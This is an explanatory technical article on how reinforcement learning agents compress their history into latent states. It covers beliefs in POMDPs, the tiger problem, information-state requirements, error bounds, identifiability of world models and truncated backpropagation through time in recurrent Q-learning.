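# Latent states in reinforcement learning: how agents compress their history, and how to check and constrain the result

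## What a latent state is and what it stands in for

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to act in an environment. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image or a row of sensor readings, and chooses an action. The environment changes in response and returns a reward, a number that scores the result. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action from the information it has. A single observation often leaves out information the agent needs to choose well, so many agents also keep a summary of what they have observed and done so far. When a neural network learns to produce that summary as a vector of numbers, the vector is a latent state.

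The agent's aim is reward over the long run. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the return as the sum of future rewards, with each reward shrunk by a discount factor γ for every step of delay:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86. The value function gives the expected return from a state under a given policy, and the Q-function gives the expected return for a state and a first action. An agent that has the Q-function of the best possible policy can act optimally by picking the action with the largest Q-value at every step.

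Here, a state is a description of the environment so complete that knowing the past would not improve a forecast of the next state and reward. If every observation contains the full state, the problem is a Markov decision process (MDP), and a policy needs only the latest observation. Most cameras and sensors don't capture the full state.

### What one observation leaves out

In the video game Pong, a single screen shows the positions of the ball and paddles but not the ball's velocity, as Hausknecht and Stone (2015) point out in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*. The same screen can appear when the ball is moving toward the player's paddle and when it is moving away, although the two situations call for different moves. A policy that uses only the current screen has to make the same move in both.

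Velocity is a change of position over time, so measuring it takes at least two images. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning system for Atari games, therefore took the last four screens as its input. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 introduction to the field, still teaches this technique, called frame stacking, but notes that the velocity it yields is only approximate. Four screens are mostly enough for Atari. Hausknecht and Stone could not find a game among the 49 in the original DQN work that was still partially observable with four screens of input.

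A fixed window of observations fails when something important happened before it began or when observations inside it are missing. Hausknecht and Stone built Flickering Pong as an example of the second case. Each screen goes blank with probability one half, so a window of four screens has sixteen equally likely patterns of blank and visible screens. Five of these contain at most one visible screen and so give no information about velocity.

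In general, an agent needs its history, which is everything it has observed and done so far, in order. At time t the history is o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ, where o stands for an observation and a for an action. It includes actions because the same observation can mean different things after different actions. The history contains all the information available to the agent, but it grows by one observation and one action at every step, which makes it hard to store and even harder to learn from.

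### The belief

The standard model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which each observation reveals only part of the environment's state. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines a POMDP by its possible states, actions and observations and three functions. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a takes the environment from state s to state s′. O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o after action a has led to s′. R(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s.

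An agent that has these functions can replace its history with a belief, which is the probability of each possible state given that history. Kaelbling and colleagues chose this over keeping only the most probable state because the full set of probabilities shows how uncertain the agent is, and an agent that is badly lost may do better to look for a landmark than to act on its best guess. The belief is a sufficient statistic, which means that once the agent has it, no further detail of the history would improve its knowledge of the current state or raise its expected reward.

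The belief has a second convenience. The agent can update it from the last action and the newest observation, without going back over the history. If b is the old belief, a the action and o the observation that followed, Bayes' rule gives the new belief b′ as

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / P(o | a, b)

The sum shifts the old probabilities to the states the action is likely to have led to. Multiplying by O then gives more weight to the states that make the observation likely and less to the rest. Dividing by P(o | a, b), the overall probability of the observation, makes the results add up to 1.

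Kaelbling and colleagues use a corridor of four cells to show how an agent's belief about its position changes as it moves. The third cell is the goal, and the other three look alike. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and in the opposite direction otherwise, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it is. The agent starts by assigning probability one third to each of the three cells that look alike. After one move east that does not reach the goal, its belief over the four cells is 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After a second such move, it is 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. The agent has seen the same thing throughout, yet it can now be fairly confident that it is in the last cell.

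### An example with two doors

The same paper contains an example the field still uses. A tiger is behind one of two doors, with equal probability, and a prize is behind the other. The agent can open a door or listen. Listening doesn't move the tiger, and it produces a sound from the tiger's side with probability 0.85 and from the other side with probability 0.15.

Before any sound, the belief in "left" is 0.5. After one sound from the left it is

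0.5 × 0.85 / (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.15) = 0.85

and after a second one it is

0.85 × 0.85 / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) ≈ 0.97

A sound from the right would undo one sound from the left exactly and bring the belief back to where it had been. The order of the sounds therefore makes no difference, and neither does their total number. If n is the number of lefts minus the number of rights, the odds in favour of "left" are (0.85/0.15)ⁿ, or about 5.7ⁿ, and the belief follows from n alone:

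b(left) = 1 / (1 + (0.15/0.85)ⁿ)

Six lefts and four rights give the same 0.97 as two lefts in a row. A single whole number has replaced the history.

The agent uses its belief to decide whether to listen again or open a door. Finding the prize gives a reward of 10, finding the tiger gives −100, and listening gives −1. At a belief of 0.5, opening either door has an expected reward of −45. At 0.85, opening the door on the right has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, which is still worse than the −1 for listening again. At 0.97, it is about +6.7. The best long-run policy that Kaelbling and colleagues computed is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, then open the door on the other side. When they made the sounds less reliable, correct only 65% of the time, the required lead rose from two to five, so the agent had to keep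 count over a wider range.

The agent can follow this policy without computing a probability. It can keep the count and reset it to zero when it opens a door, since opening a door restarts the game. The count is an information state, a summary that suffices for acting optimally, even though it does not look like a belief.

### Why agents seldom have the belief

Computing a belief requires the functions T and O, which an agent that learns by trial and error usually doesn't have at the start. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, give this as one of two reasons why practical algorithms work from histories. The other is the amount of computation. The update sums over every old state for every new one, which takes four terms for the tiger but a million per step for an environment with a thousand states. Atari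 games can have far more states. Hausknecht and Stone note that the console's 128 bytes of memory describe its full state, and 128 bytes can take 2¹⁰²⁴ different values, a number with 309 digits. A game visits only a tiny fraction of these, but the agent isn't told which ones. Where states are continuous, the sum becomes an integral, which in most cases has no exact solution. For that case, Lambrechts and colleagues used a particle filter, which approximates the belief with a set of sample states.

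Finding the best action for each belief requires further computation. Exact methods compare conditional plans, which fix an action for every sequence of observations that might come. If there are N plans of a given length, adding a step at the front yields |A| · N^|Ω| candidates, where |A| is the number of actions and |Ω| the number of observations. The tiger problem has three actions and two observations, so its three one-step plans become 27, then 2,187, then more than 14 million at four steps. Most candidates are useless, and Kaelbling and colleagues cut the two-step set to five, but pruning also takes a lot of computation. Hauskrecht (2000), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, concludes that exact methods are practical only for very simple problems. Even with faster computers, Murphy, in December 2025, still calls computing the belief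 and its optimal policy "wildly intractable".

### The recurrent substitute

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one item at a time and passes a vector, its hidden state, from each step to the next. In a recurrent agent that hidden state is the latent state, and the network computes it as

hₜ = u(hₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Lambrechts and colleagues set this beside the belief update, which has the same form:

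bₜ = f(bₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Both functions take the old summary, the last action and the newest observation, and return a new summary of the same size. Bayes' rule fixes f once T and O are known, but u is a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters so that the actions that follow from h earn more reward. For the tiger problem, one could write a perfect u by hand. It would store a single number in h, adding 1 after a sound from the left, subtracting 1 after a sound from the right, and returning to 0 after the agent opens a door.

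A recurrent network can learn to supply information that the current observation lacks. Hausknecht and Stone replaced one layer of DQN with a recurrent layer, gave the agent one screen per step instead of several, and found that it played Flickering Pong well. A single screen cannot show velocity, so the agent had to get that information through the recurrent layer. Individual units in that layer responded to events such as the ball bouncing off a wall or getting past the agent's paddle.

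The hidden state need not be a belief, because u and f can compute different things even though their equations have the same form. The shared form does make the idea plausible, which is why Lambrechts and colleagues tested it. Murphy warns that recurrent policies do not represent uncertainty explicitly and so will not typically plan actions to gain information, as the tiger agent does when listening is worthwhile. He adds that such behaviour can still arise when training covers a family of related tasks.

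### What training does not require

Suppose a trained recurrent agent has update u and policy π, and we replace its state h with g = φ(h), where φ is any invertible function. If the update becomes φ(u(φ⁻¹(g), a, o)) and the policy becomes π(φ⁻¹(g)), the new agent chooses exactly the same actions as the old one after every history. Both agents therefore earn the same reward, so reward alone cannot determine which version training produces. In the tiger problem, the count n, the logarithm of the odds (about 1.73 × n) and the belief itself are three codes for the same information. In a larger network, φ might mix position, velocity and the colour of the wall across all the coordinates. The network's design and the details of training probably do favour some codes over others, but there is no reason to expect the favoured codes to keep such physical quantities in separate coordinates.

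Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, introduced MuZero, an agent that plans by looking ahead in its own latent state. They trained that state to predict reward, value and policy, and stated that it need not match the environment's true state or obey any other "constraints on the semantics of state". This state was enough for MuZero to match the superhuman play of its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, even though AlphaZero was given the rules and MuZero was not.

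A latent world model, such as MuZero, has two learned parts. An encoder turns the history into the current latent state, and latent dynamics predict the next latent state from the current one and an action. Applying the latent dynamics repeatedly without new observations gives a rollout, a sequence of predicted states. Someone inspecting such an agent, or relying on its predictions outside its training task, may want guarantees that reward does not provide.

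A physical constraint is a restriction, taken from known physics, that the designer builds into the latent state or its dynamics. For example, the designer might reserve one coordinate for a cart's position and another for its velocity, and force each new position to equal the old one plus velocity times elapsed time. Without this constraint, the latent dynamics might place a cart at 1.00 metre with a velocity of 0.5 metres per second and then, 0.02 seconds later, at 1.05 metres, where the rule gives 1.01. If the error does not reduce the agent's reward, training provides no signal to correct it.

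Transition consistency concerns the match between latent dynamics and environment. It holds when predicting the next latent state gives the same result as letting the environment move and encoding what the agent then observes. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, write the condition for environments without chance as

f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)) for every state s and action a

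where f is the true transition, f̂ the learned latent dynamics, and r the map from a true state to its latent state. (Where chance plays a part, the predicted distribution of next latent states has to match the real one.) They tested three recent world models on CartPole, a simulated pole hinged to a moving cart. When the models had learned from images, their rollouts had left the real trajectory within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds of simulated time. Across the simple control tasks in the study, two of the three types of agent could nevertheless earn high reward with very inaccurate rollouts. The condition also has a loophole, in that an encoder that maps every history to the same vector satisfies it perfectly and is worthless. And it has no application to a recurrent agent that consists only of u and a policy, since such an agent makes no forecast of its next latent state.

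An agent's predictions from a latent state are probabilistically coherent when they could all come from one probability distribution, updated by the rules of probability. For example, a network might have separate outputs for the tiger's position, the reliability of the sounds and the next sound. If it gives 0.85 for "left" and 0.85 for reliability, the probability that the next sound comes from the left has to be 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745. A network whose outputs are each trained on a separate target may well give 0.60 instead, and no single distribution could give all three numbers.

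Some models, even ones built only to produce probabilities, can produce negative probabilities after learning. A hidden Markov model describes a sequence with hidden states and tables of non-negative probabilities. Observable operator models allow negative entries in the tables and require only that the probabilities they assign to observations are never negative. *Expressiveness and Learning of Hidden Quantum Markov Models* (2019) notes that one cannot tell whether a learned model meets this requirement. For predictive state representations, a closely related class, *Quantum Tensor Networks, Stochastic Processes, and Weighted Automata* (2020) cites proofs that the question is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer it for every set of parameters.

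An agent's beliefs can be coherent and still be wrong about the world. Suppose an agent in the tiger problem updates by Bayes' rule without error but treats the sounds as 65% reliable when they are 85% reliable. After one sound from the left, its belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.65, and its probability for another sound from the left is 0.545. These numbers are consistent with each other, but over many games, a first sound from the left will be followed by a second one 74.5% of the time. Only comparing the predictions with the actual sounds reveals the error.

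## Deciding what the latent state must preserve

In the tiger problem, the agent can forget the order and total number of the sounds it has heard, as long as it remembers how many more came from one side than the other. More generally, the designer of a latent state has to decide which differences between histories the encoder may ignore. *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) sorts the field's methods by three requirements, each stricter than the one before.

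In the formulas below, H is a history and H′ is the same history after one more action a and observation o′. The encoder e maps H to the latent state z = e(H) and H′ to the next latent state z′ = e(H′).

### Three requirements

The weakest requirement concerns value alone. Two histories may share a latent state only if every action is worth the same after both:

if e(H₁) = e(H₂), then Q*(H₁, a) = Q*(H₂, a) for every action a

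Here Q* is the Q-function of the best policy. Training a recurrent agent from reward alone, as in the recurrent version of DQN, targets only this requirement.

A stricter requirement is that the latent state predict the reward and its own next value:

𝔼[r | H, a] = R(z, a)

P(z′ | H, a) = P(z′ | z, a)

Both lines must hold for every history and action. Here 𝔼 is the expected value, and R is some function of the latent state and the action. Once z is known, the full history does not improve either forecast. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2020) use these two conditions as the exact definition of an information state in *Approximate information state for approximate planning and reinforcement learning*. The condition on z′ is the stochastic form of transition consistency.

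The strictest requirement keeps the condition on reward and adds a forecast of the next observation, together with an update rule u:

P(o′ | H, a) = P(o′ | z, a)

z′ = u(z, a, o′)

If the next latent state z′ depends only on the current latent state z, the action a and the new observation o′, then z must keep any information the agent will need later and can't get from future observations. Suppose an agent sees a red or green light, then a blank screen, then a door whose reward depends on the colour of the light. Right after the light, a latent state that drops the colour can still predict the next observation perfectly, because the screen will be blank either way. But the agent will know the colour at the door only if the latent state has kept it since the light. A recurrent network updates its latent state from z, a and o′ by construction. The belief can also be updated this way, and it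 predicts the next observation as well as the full history does.

### What each requirement lets the encoder discard

In a simple game, rooms A and B each have a green button and a red button. In room A, the green button gives a reward of 0.9 and ends the game. In room B, the green button gives no reward but leads to a third room, where any button gives a reward of 1 and ends the game. The red button ends the game without reward in both rooms. With a discount factor of 0.9, the green button is worth 0.9 in either room and the red button is worth 0. An encoder that only has to preserve value can therefore give both rooms the same latent state. An information state has to separate them because the green button's immediate reward differs between the rooms.

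An information state can still leave out a lot. Suppose the error of a measuring instrument drifts up or down with equal probability, and an agent decides at each step whether to pay for a recalibration. If the penalty depends only on the size of the error, that size is an information state, and the encoder can drop the sign. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues give the general form of this case, and of a second in which part of the environment affects neither the reward nor the rest of the environment. A film playing on a television in view of a robot's camera would be an example of the second. A latent state that must predict the next camera image has to keep track of the film, and one that must predict the instrument's next reading has to keep the sign of the error.

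The same paper describes a maintenance problem in which the information state is also much simpler than the belief. A machine wears down through n conditions, and the agent learns the machine's condition only when it stops the machine for an inspection. The belief is a list of n probabilities, and computing it requires the rates of wear. But the condition after the last inspection or repair, together with the time since then, is an information state, and the agent can record both without knowing the rates of wear.

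Each requirement implies the weaker ones. If z determines the probabilities of the next observation, and u turns each observation into a next latent state z′, then z also determines the probabilities of z′. If z determines the expected reward and the probabilities of z′, the agent can compute the value of every action by working backward from the last step, without using the history, so two histories with the same z must have the same Q*. The examples of the two rooms and the drifting instrument show that the weaker requirements do not imply the stronger ones.

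There is a useful partial converse. Ni and colleagues prove that an encoder which preserves value and predicts its own next latent state must also predict the reward, since

R(z, a) = Q(z, a) − γ 𝔼[maxₐ′ Q(z′, a′)]

A designer who trains an agent to predict both value and the next latent state can therefore omit a separate reward output. MuZero, by contrast, has no training target for the next latent state, and Ni and colleagues label the type of its latent state "unknown".

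Preserving only the best action requires even less than preserving value. In the tiger problem, a summary with three settings (open left, listen and open right) would be enough, but the agent could not update it from the summary and the new sound alone. Suppose the setting is "listen" and the next sound comes from the left. The correct new setting is "open right" if left sounds were already ahead by one, and "listen" if the counts were equal, so the agent would have to keep the count somewhere else.

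### Why predicting the next latent state is not enough

Transition consistency alone admits the constant encoder, which gives every history the same vector. This is the complete form of collapse.

Requiring the latent state to predict reward rules out a constant latent state only where expected rewards differ. In a maze that gives a reward only at the exit, an agent that has never reached the exit has seen only zero rewards, and a constant latent state predicts those perfectly. Requiring the latent state to predict the next observation gives better protection, because the environment supplies the target and the encoder cannot alter it to make prediction easier. When the target is the next latent state, the encoder produces both the input and the target, so it can make prediction trivial by mapping every history to the same latent state.

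By this argument, a stricter requirement might be easier to learn even though it makes the encoder keep more information. Ni and colleagues tested this by training agents that differed only in their extra prediction task, if they had one. On 20 small grid worlds with partial views and rare rewards, agents that predicted the next observation learned fastest on average, followed by agents that predicted the next latent state, and then agents with no extra task.

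The order changed when the observations contained a lot of noise. In simulated robot tasks, the researchers appended between 16 and 256 random numbers to each observation. As they added more numbers, agents that predicted observations deteriorated much faster than agents that predicted latent states. Agents trained on value alone did worse than both, although they did not need to predict the random numbers. The numbers were fresh at every step, so no summary had to store them to meet any of the three requirements. The agents must have done worse because it was hard to learn to ignore them. Ni and colleagues recommend latent prediction for noisy tasks and observation prediction for tasks with rare rewards. They call this guidance preliminary, and they did not test camera images.

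### What an approximate information state costs

A trained encoder meets these conditions only approximately. Subramanian and colleagues measure the shortfall with two numbers, ε for the reward and δ for the next latent state:

|𝔼[r | H, a] − R̂(z, a)| ≤ ε

d( P(z′ | H, a), P̂(z′ | z, a) ) ≤ δ

R̂ and P̂ are the learned predictions, and d is a distance between probability distributions. Both inequalities must hold for every history and every action.

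Suppose the agent finds the best policy for the learned model and follows it in the real environment. Compared with the best policy that uses the full history, its expected return is lower by at most

2(ε + γρδ) / (1 − γ)

The factor ρ converts a distance between distributions into a difference in expected value. It depends on d and on V̂, the value function the agent computes from its model. If d is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all next latent states, ρ is half the gap between the largest and smallest values of V̂. (This d is twice the total variation distance as most textbooks define it.) If d is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move and how far, ρ is the Lipschitz constant of V̂, the most that V̂ can change per unit of distance in latent space.

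The proof tracks how errors build up. Let α be the largest gap, over all histories, between the true optimal value and the value V̂ assigns to the latent state. At any step, the reward forecast adds at most ε to the gap. The wrong probabilities for the next latent state add at most γρδ. From the next step on, true and estimated values again differ by at most α, which counts for γα today. So

α ≤ ε + γρδ + γα

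and therefore α ≤ (ε + γρδ) / (1 − γ). The factor of 2 appears because the model may undervalue the best policy by α and overvalue the agent's own policy by α. Subramanian and colleagues carry out this argument backward from the last step of a finite problem, then let the number of steps grow without limit.

To see the size of the bound, let all rewards, real and predicted, lie between 0 and 1. V̂ then lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so with the summed differences as d, ρ is at most 1/(2(1 − γ)). The bound becomes

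2ε / (1 − γ) + γδ / (1 − γ)²

which agrees with the constants in the paper. Now set both errors to 0.01. For δ, that is the error of a model that gives probabilities of 0.505 and 0.495 to two equally likely next latent states.

| Discount factor γ | Largest possible return | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.1 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 4.2 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 101 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 10,010 |

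At γ = 0.99, a common choice, the bound exceeds the largest possible return, so it guarantees nothing. For the bound to be a tenth of that return, both errors would have to be about 0.009 at γ = 0.9, 0.001 at γ = 0.99 and 0.0001 at γ = 0.999. An earlier bound, with (1 − γ)³ in the denominator, would be about a hundred times looser at γ = 0.99. The newer bound covers the worst case, in which the errors at every step act in the same direction, so the actual loss may be far smaller.

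### Why the errors are hard to certify

The theorem's ε is the largest error over all histories, but a training loss is an average over the histories in the data. If the reward forecast is off by 1 after one history in a thousand and exact after the rest, the average error is 0.001 and ε is 1. The agent may also reach such histories more often once it acts on the model, because it will tend to choose actions that lead to histories where the forecast is too high.

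The choice of distance also causes trouble. If the next latent state is certain and the model predicts a vector that differs from it by one part in a million, the two distributions have no outcome in common, so the summed difference in probability takes its maximum of 2. The Wasserstein distance is more sensible for continuous latent states, but it brings in the Lipschitz constant of V̂. Ni and colleagues quote an upper limit for that constant, L_r / (1 − γL_p), where L_r and L_p are the Lipschitz constants of the reward function and the latent dynamics. This limit applies only if γL_p is below 1, which rules out, for example, γ = 0.99 with latent dynamics that can stretch the distance between two latent states by 2% per step (γL_p ≈ 1.01).

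A small Wasserstein error δ does not by itself show that the agent loses little reward. Dividing every latent vector by 100 and adjusting the rest of the agent to match lowers δ by a factor of 100 and raises ρ by the same factor, but the agent behaves exactly as before. Only the product ρδ is informative about the loss of reward.

When the environment involves chance, even the average error is hard to measure. The condition on z′ compares two distributions, but the agent usually sees one next observation after each history and cannot go back to draw another. The usual substitute is the squared distance between the predicted and the observed next latent state. Ni and colleagues show that its expected value is

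𝔼‖ẑ − z′‖² = ‖ẑ − 𝔼[z′]‖² + variance of z′

where ẑ is the prediction. The last term is there even if the model is perfect. In the tiger problem, take the belief as the latent state, and suppose it stands at 0.85. After one more sound it will be 0.97 with probability 0.745, or 0.5 with probability 0.255. The best single prediction is the average, 0.85, and its expected squared error is about 0.042. The loss cannot fall below that unless the encoder changes, and a constant encoder would bring it to zero. The best prediction is also a value that the belief will certainly not have after the next sound. Matching the average of z′ is a weaker condition than matching its distribution, and the theorem needs the distribution.

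Subramanian and colleagues train by minimizing a weighted sum of squared errors, λε² + (1 − λ)δ². This is a sound use of the theorem, which identifies the errors that reduce reward, but a low training loss does not guarantee near-optimal reward.

### A perfect summary is not unique

Now suppose that every error is zero. The coordinates of the latent state may still correspond to nothing a physicist would recognise.

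Take a cart with position x and velocity v, and a time step of 0.1 seconds. Without friction or force, the new position is x + 0.1v and the velocity stays the same. As a matrix acting on the pair (x, v), the dynamics are

A = [[1, 0.1], [0, 1]]

Suppose an encoder stores x + v and x − v instead. The matrix that makes this change of coordinates is

T = [[1, 1], [1, −1]]

and the dynamics in the new coordinates are

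TAT⁻¹ = [[1.05, −0.05], [0.05, 0.95]]

If the cart is at 2 metres and moves at 1 metre per second, its latent state is (3, 1). The new matrix takes this to (3.1, 1.1). Half the sum of the two coordinates is 2.1, the correct new position, and half the difference is 1, the correct velocity. Every later prediction also matches the original model's. Any reward that depends on x and v can be computed from the new pair, so the latent state meets all three requirements exactly as well as the original. But each coordinate mixes position with velocity, and someone who saw only the new matrix would not easily recognise a cart rolling at constant speed.

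The two matrices still have the same eigenvalues, which describe how fast motion grows, decays or oscillates, so an auditor can compare those with the physics without knowing T. A linear formula also recovers x and v from the latent state, so this kind of mixing is fairly mild.

Nonlinear changes of coordinates can hide more. Let the encoder store x and w = v + x². The dynamics become

x′ = x + 0.1(w − x²)

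w′ = w − x² + (x′)²

The cart at 2 metres and 1 metre per second now has the latent state (2, 5), which becomes (2.1, 5.41). Subtracting 2.1² from 5.41 gives the velocity, 1. The predictions are again perfect, but the dynamics now look nonlinear, and no linear formula recovers the velocity everywhere.

An invertible change of coordinates does not reduce reward, as with the tiger agent's count and belief, but it matters to anyone who wants to act on a single variable. *DSReg* (2026) gives the examples of a controller that moves one object and a monitor that watches one factor. A monitor that should raise an alarm when velocity exceeds a limit could not use a threshold on the coordinate w.

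### When theory recovers the true variables

Identifiability means that any latent state satisfying the training objective is guaranteed to match the true variables up to a known ambiguity, such as a rotation. The cart example shows that accurate prediction alone does not guarantee this. To prove identifiability, researchers therefore add assumptions about the environment and choose a training objective that uses them.

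González Laiz, Schmidt and Schneider (2024), in *Self-supervised contrastive learning performs non-linear system identification*, proved a result for contrastive learning, which trains a model to pick out the true next observation from a set that also contains randomly chosen ones. Their encoder turns each observation into a latent state, and a dynamics model moves the current latent state one step forward. The closer a candidate lies to that prediction, the higher its score. (The full theorem includes a correction for states that are common in the data.)

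They assume that the true state s changes as s′ = f(s) + noise, where f is invertible and the noise is Gaussian with the same distribution at every step. They also assume that no two states produce the same observation, and that training finds the best possible fit to unlimited data. The latent state is then Ls + b for some invertible matrix L and fixed vector b, and the learned dynamics are

f̂(z) = L f(L⁻¹(z − b)) + b

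The noise makes this possible. It scatters the next state around f(s) in a cloud of fixed shape, and the model has to reproduce the likelihood of each point in the cloud using only distances in latent space. An encoder that stored v + x² would stretch the cloud differently in different places, so the distances would not match the likelihoods.

The theorem thus excludes v + x² but not x + v and x − v. Under its assumptions, L is a rotation or reflection combined with a scaling set by the noise. If the noise is equally strong in position and velocity, the matrix T has this form, because it is a reflection scaled by √2.

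The theory also predicts that contrastive learning fails without a dynamics model, when it assumes that the next latent state resembles the current one. González Laiz and colleagues tested this on simulated systems with three slowly rotating latent variables, giving the model 50 scrambled measurements of them. A linear fit between the learned and true variables explained 99% of the variance with a linear dynamics model, but 74% without one, and the results without one varied widely between runs.

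In a partially observable problem, the most troublesome assumption is that no two states look alike. A single screen of Pong violates it. González Laiz and colleagues suggest giving the encoder several successive observations, which is frame stacking and has the same limits. The assumption that the dynamics are invertible can also be a problem. If carts that hit a wall at different speeds all come to rest against it, the next state no longer determines the previous one.

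Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, obtained a tighter result for LeJEPA, a method that gives successive observations similar latent states. To prevent collapse, it also pushes the overall distribution of latent states toward a standard Gaussian, with independent coordinates of mean 0 and variance 1. In the environments they consider, the true variables have that same distribution and change according to

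s′ = ρs + √(1 − ρ²) · noise

where ρ, between 0 and 1, is now the correlation between successive values of each variable. If training reaches the optimum, the latent state is a rotation or reflection of the true variables.

Their proof splits each latent coordinate into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, with shares w₁, w₂, w₃, … of its variance. The correlation between successive values of the coordinate is then

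w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …

With ρ = 0.9, a purely linear coordinate has a correlation of 0.9. If half its variance is quadratic, the correlation drops to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.855. Training for similarity between successive latent states therefore removes every nonlinear part. Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse, that among environments with independent variables, additive noise and a distribution that does not change over time, this guarantee holds only for the Gaussian.

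When training stops short of the optimum, the guarantee weakens gradually. Let g be the excess of the similarity loss over its minimum and k the error in the covariance of the latent state. The expected squared distance to the nearest rotation of the true variables is at most D + (k + D)², where D = g / (2ρ(1 − ρ)). With ρ = 0.99, k = 0 and g = 0.001, the bound is about 0.053, compared with a variance of 1 for each true variable. With ρ = 0.5 instead, it is about 0.002. The bound is loosest for variables that hardly change between observations, although recovery in the experiments was often best for these variables.

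These assumptions suit reinforcement learning poorly, because the agent's policy determines which states appear in the data. Klindt and colleagues trained encoders on images of a simulated arm with two joints. When they drew the joint angles from the Gaussian process above, a linear fit explained up to 95% of the variance. When they used recordings of a trained agent reaching for targets, the fit never explained more than 50%. The theorem also requires each variable to evolve from its own past value alone, so it doesn't cover the cart, whose new position depends on its velocity.

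*On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) points out that the LeJEPA theory covers passive observation and does not establish that a model recovers how the state responds to different actions. Klindt and colleagues likewise leave the action-dependent part for the agent to learn.

Where the guarantee holds, the latent state may still be a rotated version of the true variables, but this is harmless for many purposes. Klindt and colleagues prove that if rotation does not change costs, for example because they depend only on the distance to a goal, planning in the latent space gives the same actions as planning with the true variables. A monitor that watches velocity needs the individual variables, which *DSReg*, published in October 2026, claims to recover up to their order and sign. Even then, someone would have to compare the coordinates with known positions and velocities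 to learn which coordinate is which, and whether a rising value means that the cart is moving left or right.

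## Training a recurrent memory from reward

The simplest way to train a latent state is from reward. In recurrent Q-learning, a recurrent network turns the history into a latent state h, and an output layer turns h into a Q-value for each action. One error signal trains both the network and the output layer. Hausknecht and Stone trained their recurrent version of DQN this way. This training only requires the latent state to preserve the information needed to predict value.

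### One training step

The agent stores its experience in a replay buffer, a large record of past episodes, and trains on samples from it. Morad, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Reinforcement Learning with Memoroids*, write out the update. The network runs over a sampled sequence and computes a latent state at every step. It then compares its Q-value for the action the agent took with a target:

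yₜ = rₜ + γ maxₐ Q⁻(h⁻ₜ₊₁, a)

The minus signs mark a target network, a copy of the agent's network whose parameters slowly follow the original's, so that the target yₜ doesn't change abruptly with every update. At the end of an episode, the target is the reward alone. Training changes the network's parameters to reduce the squared difference between Q(hₜ, aₜ) and yₜ.

Take an agent in the tiger problem whose memory is a single number:

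hₜ = λhₜ₋₁ + wxₜ

Here x is 1 for a sound from the left and −1 for a sound from the right. With λ = 1 and w = 1, h would be the count that the best policy needs. Suppose instead that λ = 0.5 and w = 1, h starts at 0, and the output layer computes the value of opening the right-hand door as 4h − 2. The agent hears two sounds from the left, opens the right-hand door and receives 10. To keep the example short, the game ends there.

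The latent state is 1 after the first sound and 1.5 after the second, so the Q-value is 4, which is 6 too low. If the loss is half the squared error, its derivative with respect to the final latent state is −6 × 4 = −24, where 4 is the slope of the Q-value with respect to that state. The derivative with respect to λ is also −24, because λ multiplied a latent state of 1. The parameter w affects the final state through both sounds. The second sound contributes −24, and the first contributes −24 × 0.5 = −12 because its effect was multiplied by λ. The derivative with respect to w is therefore −36.

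With a step size of 0.01, λ rises from 0.5 to 0.74 and w from 1 to 1.36. Even with the output layer unchanged, the Q-value for the same two sounds rises to about 7.5. λ also moves closer to the value it would have in a true count, although the loss has no term for counting.

Working backward through the steps in this way is called backpropagation through time. An observation's contribution to the gradient shrinks or grows with each step between it and the error. In this example, each step multiplies the contribution by λ. Over 100 steps, λ = 0.99 leaves 37% of it and λ = 0.9 leaves 0.003%. A network that forgets quickly therefore gets little training signal to retain information for longer.

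### Cutting the gradient short

Backpropagation through a long episode takes a lot of memory. It is also slow for most recurrent networks, because each step has to wait for the one before. Most software therefore uses truncated backpropagation through time, which cuts episodes into segments of fixed length and computes the gradient within each segment separately.

In the tiger example, suppose the cut falls between the two sounds. If the second segment starts from the saved latent state of 1, the derivative for λ is still −24, but the derivative for w drops from −36 to −24. Training can still change how the agent uses the saved state, but not how the agent produced it. If the second segment starts from zero instead, the derivative for λ is also zero, and the agent can't learn from this episode that the first sound was useful.

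Morad and colleagues tested the effect on a task whose reward depends only on the last ten steps. They trained on ten-step segments, which should have been long enough, then measured how strongly each observation in an episode influenced the final Q-value. For one type of memory, roughly 90% of the influence came from observations too old to affect the reward. During training, the network had never made estimates with observations that old in its memory. Training on whole episodes did not completely remove the dependence.

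One alternative to training on segments of episodes is to join whole episodes end to end and reset the memory at each boundary. On POPGym, a collection of partially observable test tasks, agents trained this way learned faster than agents trained on segments in nearly every combination of task and memory. Longer segments always did better than shorter ones. A full training run took about 887 seconds with either method, but only because these memories can process many steps in parallel.

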